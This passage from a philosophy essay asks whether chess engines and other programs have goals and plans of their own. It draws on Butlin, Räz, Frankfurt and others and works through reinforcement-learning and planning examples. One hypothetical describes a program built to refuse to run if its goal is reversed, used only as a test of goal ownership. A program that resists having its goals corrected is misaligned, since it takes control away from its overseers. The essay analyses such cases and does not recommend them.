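Butlin thinks the requirement is still too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to produce the label "panda" when its internal activity matched pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin thinks this is because AlexNet learned the right response to each picture separately, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.

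Reinforcement learning can provide this. In one common method, called Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

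Suppose a program can take a pawn now, for a reward of 1, or play a quiet move that earns nothing but lets it take a queen next turn, for a reward of 9. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let the program correct each estimate by half the error. If it tries the quiet line three times, its estimates change as follows:

| Times through the quiet line | Estimate for the quiet move | Estimate for taking the queen |
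|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 7.88 |

The estimate for taking the pawn can never rise above 1 if nothing else follows from it. By the second time through, the program's estimate for the quiet move is higher, although that move has never earned a reward, because credit for the queen has passed back to the move that made the capture possible.

Butlin denies that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is enough for agency, because such planning involves no learning. STRIPS fails his test, and so does a basic Monte Carlo program that starts with the rules of the game and no experience. The program R-Max passes. It builds its own tables of where each action leads and how rewarding each state is, then looks ahead a fixed number of steps and picks the action that starts the best sequence. A hand-written planner might run the same search on the same model,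 but only R-Max would have learned the model from experience.

The searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is not an agent on Butlin's account either. It learned from Stockfish's estimates, and Butlin holds that a system trained to imitate an agent is not itself an agent, even if the two behave identically. Today's Stockfish is a harder case because it has both a trained evaluation and a search that is sensitive to what moves make possible. But the evaluation was trained on positions that had already been scored, not on the consequences of Stockfish's own moves, so its learning and its sensitivity to consequences are not connected in the way Butlin has in mind.

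AlphaZero seems to pass Butlin's test for agency. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, which determine where each move leads, but it learned which positions are promising by playing against itself, and every move in those games affected the positions it met later. Training on the results of whole games resembles Monte Carlo control, in which a program averages the rewards that followed each of its choices. Butlin accepts that method as sufficient for agency. He also thinks a trained system remains an agent after its developers stop the training, because the learning still explains what it does.

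However, AlphaZero learned how to win without learning that winning was worth anything. If its designers had reversed the reward before training, the same procedure would have produced an expert at losing. Under the learning requirement, it therefore seems that AlphaZero has its own judgement about means, but its final goal still belongs to its designers, as Popa claimed.

This is a less serious problem than it looks, because the bird is in much the same position. It learned that red pellets taste good, but it didn't learn to care about taste. If only learned final goals counted, most animals would have none.

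Butlin has a further reason for saying that learners have goals. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. Similarly, AlphaZero kept certain habits of play because they led to wins, and this history sets a standard by which its moves succeed or fail. Butlin calls this standard a goal because it applies to the whole system, not just to one of its parts. He adds that having a goal in this sense is different from a person having a goal in mind. Dung also looks for the ability to develop new goals in a highly autonomous system, as cats acquire new preferences during their lives, but AlphaZero never acquired a goal besides winning.

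Basing goals on history is awkward for software because people can copy it. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent, because it would have learned nothing. A copy of Leela's trained network newly installed on a laptop has never played a game there. But real training shaped the copied network, whereas chance formed the replica's brain, so it would be natural to say that the network's history carries over. Thousands of copies would then share one history, making it less clear what any particular copy has made its own.

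### Approving of a goal

Besides learning to bake, the baker's daughter could ask herself whether she wants her parents' life, and decide that she does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of reflection central to his account of what it is to be a person. People have desires about their desires. One drug addict may crave the drug and wish he didn't, while another craves it and is glad to. Only the second identifies with his desire. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act.

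Unlike the reluctant addict, a chess engine can't evaluate its own goal. It scores moves by how well they serve that goal. Reversing the sign in the first example met with no objection because the program has no standard other than winning on which to base one.

A programmer could add a routine that checks the goal specification before each search and refuses to run if a win no longer has a positive score. The program would then resist having its goal reversed, but any password-protected setting also resists change. The routine would give the program no more reason to favour winning than the search did, and the programmer could reverse it too. Gary Watson raised a similar problem for Frankfurt in 1975. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should represent the person's own view any more than the first one did. Watson suggested that people also have values,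 which are judgements about what is worth wanting, but a searching program has nothing like these either.

So resistance to change is a poor test of who owns a goal, since a program can resist a change to a goal it doesn't own. A person can also own a goal that would be easy to change. If a pill could make the traveller dislike musicals, that wouldn't mean her present love of them belongs to somebody else.

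Frankfurt classed all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, together with very young children. A dog that wants its ball presumably has no opinion about whether it ought to want it. Dung is more cautious and allows that some intelligent animals may be able to reflect on their reasons. But few people would say that a dog's wish for its ball belongs to somebody else just because the dog can't reflect on it. Frankfurt's account describes something valuable that people can do with their goals and an engine can't. But dogs can't do it either, so it can't be what separates the dog's goal from the engine's.

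### Owning the mechanism

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends a less demanding proposal for a thin notion of agency that doesn't require reasons or intentions. He argues that an agent need only own the mechanism that produces its actions, and that it comes to own the mechanism by learning. He tests the idea on a simple program that uses a method called projective simulation.

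The program stores a network of remembered situations and actions, with a probability for each step from one to another. In the simplest case, it defends a line against an attacker who shows an arrow before moving left or right. The defender has to move the same way, but it starts without knowing what the arrows mean. Each link from an arrow a to a move m has a weight h, and the program picks a move with probability

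p(m | a) = h(a, m) ÷ the sum of the weights of all links from a

All the weights begin at 1, so the defender starts by guessing. A successful block adds 1 to the weight of the link it used. After one success with the right arrow, the weights are 2 and 1, and the chance of moving right next time is 2/3. After ten successes, it is 11/12, or about 92%.

The attacker then starts pointing the wrong way. With weights of 11 and 1, the defender would be right only one time in twelve. In the simulations that Räz describes, the attacker switched after 250 rounds, and the success rate of one version of the program fell from over 90% to under 10% before climbing back to its earlier level. Programs that gave old successes gradually less weight recovered faster, but they succeeded slightly less often when the meaning of the arrows didn't change.

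Räz compares the learner with three other programs:

| Program | Success before the change | Success after the change | Does it own its mechanism, according to Räz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the arrow | 100% | 0% | No |
| Moves at random | 50% | 50% | No |
| Repeats a response that worked and switches after a failure | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | No |
| Projective simulation | Rises above 90% | Drops below 10%, then recovers | Yes, to a very small degree |

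Räz excludes the program that switches after a failure, even though it copes with the change better than the learner does and its behaviour depends on its past. The reason is that its designers anticipated the change and specified how it should respond to every possible history. But the learner's designers also wrote a rule for adjusting its weights after every possible result, and Räz acknowledges that this rule is theirs. The two programs therefore seem to differ in degree. In more complicated versions of projective simulation, the program can add to its own network, which leaves less for the designers to decide.

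A second test shows why designers might want to hand over control. The program has to find a star in a maze of 54 squares, some of them walls, and gets a reward only when it reaches the star. At first it takes several hundred steps. With a rule that gives more credit to recent moves, it eventually needs about 15, one more than the shortest route. Räz points out that a program without learning would need a stored route for every possible maze, and the number of mazes soon becomes unmanageable.

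This comparison leaves out search, which could also solve the maze. Given a map, a planner like STRIPS could find a 14-step route on its first attempt, with no stored routes or experience. Räz's thesis excludes it because it did not learn its mechanism. But his main complaint about the hard-wired programs was that their designers had already worked out what they should do, and this isn't true of search. Stockfish's programmers have never seen most of the positions it meets, can't predict its moves, and would lose to it. In one sense the engine's choice of move is its own, since nobody else made it, but its programmers supplied the standard by which it chose.

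Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, would say that even the choice of move isn't up to the engine. They describe agents as systems that things can be "up to", and they require an agent's actions to reflect its individual experience. It is up to a cat, for example, whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover can do impressive things by itself, but in their view people have prescribed whether and how it explores.

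Stockfish does poorly by this standard. Two newly installed copies with the same settings, each running on one processor core and searching the same number of positions, will choose the same move, because neither has a past that could affect its choice. The cat doesn't fully control its goals either, since van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't think it is up to the cat whether it eats catnip. But the cat differs from Stockfish in having learned from its own experience what happens when it pushes glasses off tables.

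### Where the program ends

All these arguments depend on knowing where the program stops and the rest of the world begins. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that where we draw this boundary is partly a choice. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They claim that each condition depends on a decision by whoever is applying it, and they call the four decisions together a reference frame.

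An example from the physicist Niels Bohr concerns the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. A person using a stick may treat it as an object in her hand or as part of what she acts and feels with. Goals also depend on interpretation. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, so an observer needs a further principle to decide which goals to take seriously. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A chess engine adapts in one sense, because it plays different moves in different positions, but it may follow the same fixed rule throughout, and Butlin or Räz would want the rule itself to change.

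The claim that a planner's goal is an input also depends on a boundary, as the following frames for a chess engine and its user show:

| Boundary drawn around | Where the goal is | What happens when someone reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The search routine alone | Outside, arriving with the position | The routine receives a different input |
| The search routine and its scoring | Inside | The system itself changes |
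| The program and its user | Inside, along with the user's reasons for having it | The pair changes its mind, if the user made the change |

If we draw the widest boundary, so that the system includes its user, it is no longer odd to say the system has a goal of its own. A driver and her route planner together intend to reach the airport, and when traffic gets worse, they change their route but keep their destination.

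Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, although they also mention Dennett's view that some ways of describing a system are more useful than others. In the driver's case, there is good reason to consider the driver and the planner separately, since the pair intends to reach the airport only because she does. If she lost her phone, she would still intend to get there and could use a paper map. If she cancelled the trip, the planner could still find the route, but nobody would intend to take it.

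The wider boundary is more informative when the program and its user both shape the plan. Some correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows engines. A player might spend a week exploring a position with one, reject its first choice because she doesn't like the resulting endgame, and settle on a slow manoeuvre that she would not have found alone. The engine found the moves, but it will search afresh next week whatever she has decided, so the manoeuvre will remain the plan only if she sticks to it.

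## Whether having plans requires a life outside the task

One possible reason to deny that a chess engine has plans of its own is that it has no life outside the task. A correspondence player who settles on a slow manoeuvre has to fit her chess around a job, a family and perhaps a few other games, while the engine that helped her has nothing else to do. "No life outside the task" could mean that the engine has only one project, that its desires are useless away from a chessboard, or that it has nothing at stake. It could also mean only that the engine is narrower than a person, which would make the difference one of degree.

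### Competing projects

Bratman gives two reasons for having intentions, which are that they save thought and help with coordination. Both reasons become stronger when a person is trying to do more things. A chess engine has only its game to play, but it still has to divide the time on its clock among its moves.

Suppose the engine has 60 seconds left for about 20 more moves. That allows three seconds each on average, but it will do better if it spends ten on a difficult move and one on an obvious recapture. Stockfish calculates a target for each move from the time remaining, and searches for longer when its best move so far keeps changing. A human player might decide early on to keep ten minutes for the endgame, and stick to that even when she is tempted to use them on a hard position. Stockfish's formula also saves time for later, but it recalculates the amount on every move. The engine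 also has no other projects to weigh against the game, because it can use its time only to improve its chances of winning or drawing.

Resigning is a clearer example of a choice that can depend on having other projects. A person in a lost position may resign because she would rather have dinner. An engine playing only one game gains nothing by resigning, since its opponent might still blunder. AlphaGo Zero did resign hopeless games during training, which saved computing time for other games, but its developers chose that rule for their own purposes. They also made it play a tenth of its games to the end to check that it wasn't resigning games it could have won.

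A programmer can easily give a program several goals that compete. In what computer scientists call oversubscription planning, a planner receives more goals than it can achieve, with a value for each, and has to choose among them. Suppose a rover has 10 units of battery and three possible jobs:

| Job | Battery needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph a crater | 6 | 8 |
| Collect a rock | 5 | 5 |
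| Clean a sensor | 4 | 5 |

The most valuable combination it has enough units for is the photograph and the sensor, worth 13 together, so the planner drops the rock. If a new job then arrives that needs 6 units and is worth 9, the planner drops the crater just as readily. Adding up the values turns three competing goals into one goal, a high total, which the planner pursues much as an engine pursues a win.

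In a 2023 report on consciousness in AI, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues list agency as one indicator of consciousness. They describe agency as learning from feedback and choosing outputs so as to pursue goals, especially where this involves responding flexibly to competing goals. The rover's planner is flexible but doesn't learn, so it meets only part of this description.

Flexibility can also work against commitment. Suppose an animal's food and water are ten minutes' walk apart, and it always attends to whichever need is greater. It drinks until it is slightly more hungry than thirsty, walks to the food, eats until it is slightly more thirsty than hungry, and walks back. It responds to both needs but spends most of the day walking. An animal that kept drinking until it was full would do better, but so would one that looked ahead and took the walking time into account. Sticking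 to a decision can therefore solve problems created by competing goals, but forward search can solve some of them too.

### Desires that stay on the board

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg think a chess program is narrow because of its desires. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), they argue that however good AlphaZero became at chess, it could never turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation. They are arguing against a scenario in which a specialised program becomes a general agent as it improves itself.

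Jebari and Lundborg define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes are likely to bring something about. They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it produces different desires in different places, such as a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby. AlphaZero's desire to get its pieces into a winning position produces only desires about a chessboard. They distinguish this from a desire to win chess matches, which would lead a program with the right beliefs to try to persuade people to play against it.

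Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. An agent can learn new beliefs from the world, but by itself it can get new desires only from desires it already has.
3. A desire that an agent gets in this way is never more productive than the desires it came from.
4. AlphaZero's desires concern only the chessboard.
5. So AlphaZero cannot become a general agent by itself.

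The second premise depends on a difference between beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window and find that she is wrong, but nothing she sees there can correct a wish for rain. A pawn move illustrates the third premise. AlphaZero can use its desire for a winning position to derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but it could not derive the desire to win from the desire to move the pawn.

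A post on the Alignment Forum, *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that if new desires came only from old ones, no program could acquire its first desire. A program that learns to play the video game StarCraft starts with no desire to win and ends up with one, because training changes its parameters. Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences, such as a programmer or natural selection, and could count training as one. But the training procedure could equally count as part of the agent, in which case the agent has acquired the desire by itself.

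General-purpose language models make this objection more serious. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text, which looks at least as narrow as winning at chess. With further training and suitable tools, it can do many different jobs. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe a user who asks an agent for a cinema ticket. The agent checks showtimes and reviews, considers what the user usually likes, and buys a ticket. The same model might later repair a website.

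The third premise still holds as a claim about how agents derive one desire from another, since nobody supposes that the model worked out that buying tickets would help it predict text. But these models undermine the inference from a narrow training objective to a narrow agent. The training text came from people pursuing many different aims, and a model that learned to continue it also learned a good deal about how to pursue them. Jebari and Lundborg still seem right about AlphaZero. Its learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed a separately trained network, and no amount of chess training would have taught the chess network to play shogi.

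Even so, narrow desires don't show that AlphaZero has no plans. By Jebari and Lundborg's own definition, it wants to win and therefore wants to push a pawn, which is a simple case of adopting a means to an end. Their definition is generous, though, since they also credit a thermostat with a desire to turn on the air conditioning at a certain reading. Generality doesn't guarantee planning either, since they count cats as very general agents and a cat may do little planning. Narrow desires limit what an agent's plans can be about, but showing that they prevent the agent from having any plans would take a separate argument.

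### Nothing to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in a 1979 essay that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, recounts one of his examples. A dog frightens a woman's pet rat, which runs up her trouser leg. "Very sheepishly", she lets down her jeans in public to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful, and a translator can choose the right one only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing. Haugeland thought that understanding embarrassment requires a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed.

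This complaint has not held up well as a prediction about what machines could do. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, note that language models can translate with sensitivity to context and explain jokes. Either the models care about something or translating the story doesn't require caring, and the second seems more likely. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends a version of the complaint that is harder to test, in which any genuine understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. A machine could then translate every story correctly and still understand none of them, but we would need some reason other than its translations to believe that.

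In *Semantic engines* (1981), Haugeland himself saw the difficulty when he considered the argument that a system can't really mean anything unless it has a stake in what it says. He replied that whether a computer could care is itself in dispute. A robot that seemed disappointed, ambitious or offended in the right circumstances would be hard to dismiss as an unfeeling piece of metal. He thought it more promising to argue that machines would never even seem to have the full range of human common sense, an argument that language models have since weakened.

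In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland connected caring with commitment. When a result conflicts with her theory, a scientist has to care enough to try to resolve the conflict and, if that keeps failing, to face giving up the theory. He added that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a machine cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. This describes something important about many human commitments, since the traveller knows she could call off her trip, but it is too demanding as a condition for having any plan. A small child who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits has a plan, though she has probably never considered what she is prepared to stand by.

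Biology offers a more exact account of having a stake. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** it regulates those dealings by standards that come from the system itself.

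A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It produces its own membrane, it propels itself, and it needs the sugar to survive, so sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone thinks.

The second condition is the hardest to state, because a system and its environment always affect each other. With S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment, Barandiaran and colleagues write:

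dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

These equations give the rates at which the two states change, and Q stands for the conditions under which they interact. So far the system and the environment are on equal terms. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, in which the system changes one of those conditions, p, over some period T:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is in Q

A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who slips off it fall in almost the same way. The difference is that the diver's own muscles pushed her off.

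The table applies the conditions to several cases. Barandiaran and colleagues judge the living ones, and Barandiaran and Almendros judge the language model.

| System | Marks itself off | Source of the interaction | Has its own norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes |
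| Language model with tools | No | Partly | No |
| Chess engine | No | Partly | No |

The engine gets the same results as the language model because people build and maintain it, it acts only when someone gives it a position, and its programmers decided what counts as success.

Losing a game also does Stockfish no harm. A bacterium dies if it goes without food for long enough, but Stockfish is the same file after a loss and will play the next game just as well. A tournament organiser could delete every engine that lost a match, but the engines' searches would take no account of this. If a programmer added deletion to the scores as a large negative number, the engine would avoid certain results more strongly, but it still wouldn't do anything to maintain itself, and its owner would still pay for the electricity and replace the disk.

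Having a stake of this kind isn't enough for having plans, since the bacterium has a stake but no plans. To show that it is necessary, a critic could argue that only agents have intentions and that only systems that maintain themselves are agents. Barandiaran and colleagues support the second claim with a regress argument. If an observer has to draw the boundary around a system, something must draw the boundary around the observer, and so on until we reach a being that draws its own. At most this shows that some beings must draw their own boundaries, not that every agent must.

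The conditions may not even exclude machines permanently. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that they don't mention being alive. Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that a network of habits can sustain an identity with its own norms, so that someone who sees herself as a philosopher will work hard to get a paragraph right. Most human plans depend on milder stakes like this. The traveller won't die if she misses the musical, but she will lose an evening she wanted. For plans like hers, having a stake means little more than having desires, so the question is again whether the engine has a goal of its own.

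### Narrow agents with plans

Chai and Railton, whose paper was updated in July 2026, describe each system by a profile of capacities instead of drawing a single line between agents and everything else. There are seven capacities: representing its surroundings and itself, pursuing goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has a modest profile because it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a modest profile.

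They treat the range of an agent's activities as separate from its ability to plan. AlphaGo is a specialist, but a specialist can plan many steps ahead, and a generalist can live mostly from moment to moment. Like Dung's planning dimension, planning capacity as they define it combines two abilities. In their account, these are forming a sequence of actions and carrying it out over time, and a chess engine clearly has only the first.

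People who work on AI safety also ask how far ahead and how widely a system's concerns extend (scale), whether it understands that it is part of the world it affects (self-awareness), whether its parts all work towards one plan (unity), and whether it adapts when circumstances change (adaptability). A chess engine does well on unity and adaptability, and badly on scale and self-awareness. Scale greatly affects how much harm a system might do, but it has little to do with whether the system has plans. Someone who intends to finish a crossword before her train arrives has a plan, though a very small one.

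A person with only one aim in life can also have plans. Suppose a climber cares about nothing except reaching a certain summit. She still has to get a permit before she can hire a guide, and she has to be fit by the time the season opens. She will settle some of these things early so that she can work on the rest. Intentions are useful to her because she can't repeat all the thinking every day and because other people need to know what she will do. An engine also needs many steps to reach its one aim, but it can recompute them all on every turn.

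An agent does not need a long life to have plans, either. Imagine a creature that comes into existence fully grown at noon, wants only to cross a river, and will die at three. It inspects two fords, decides on the northern one, and walks there without going back to look at the other. It would be odd to deny that it intended to use the northern ford just because it had no plans beyond crossing the river.

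Intentions may have evolved because they helped our ancestors, who had many needs, little time to think and companions who relied on them. Creatures with wide lives therefore plausibly had to come first. But the reason something evolved need not be part of what it is. Eyes evolved partly because they helped animals find food and escape predators, and a well-fed zoo animal with no predators can still see.

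### An engine with a delivery round

We can test whether having plans requires a wider life by giving a chess engine more to do, one step at a time. Suppose Stockfish is playing a correspondence game on a computer in a bakery. The baker adds a second task, working out each morning's delivery route, and gives each task its own processor. The search for moves and the search for routes don't affect each other, so two separate programs would do just as well.

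Next, the baker removes one of the processors and allows a single hour, from four to five in the morning, for both tasks. Every minute spent on chess is now a minute lost to the route. The program could keep comparing what another minute would add to each task, but suppose each comparison takes two minutes:

| How often it compares the tasks | Minutes spent comparing | Minutes left for the tasks |
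|---|---|---|
| Once, at four o'clock | 2 | 58 |
| Every ten minutes | 12 | 48 |
| Every four minutes | 30 | 30 |

The program now benefits from deciding how to divide the hour and then sticking to that decision. But this is because comparing options takes time, and the Tileworld agent benefited from commitment in a similar way with only one kind of task.

Then the baker starts to rely on the program. At half past four it sends her a route, and she loads the van with the first customer's bread nearest the doors. At ten to five it finds a route three minutes shorter, but reloading the van would take fifteen. A programmer could handle this by subtracting fifteen minutes from the time any new route saves. The program would then keep the old route here but switch to one that saved twenty minutes. Switching might well be sensible, but the baker couldn't predict it without knowing which routes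 the program was still comparing.

Alternatively, the programmer could make the route binding once the program has sent it. Later searches would then look only for ways to carry out the route, such as a detour around a closed street. The program would reconsider the route only if something serious happened, such as the van breaking down. The baker could now rely on the message alone. The program would also have to fit its chess around the route, keeping five minutes free to work out detours even if it could have used them to analyze a promising bishop sacrifice.

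The stored route now does most of what Bratman expects of an intention, but only because the programmer made it binding. The second task and the baker's reliance weren't enough. A program that sent the baker a new route every few minutes would have just as much of a life outside the task, and she would soon stop using it. If we take away the chess game and the baker, the program with the binding route will still keep to it. The program itself never has anything to lose, since the customers complain to the baker when the bread is late.
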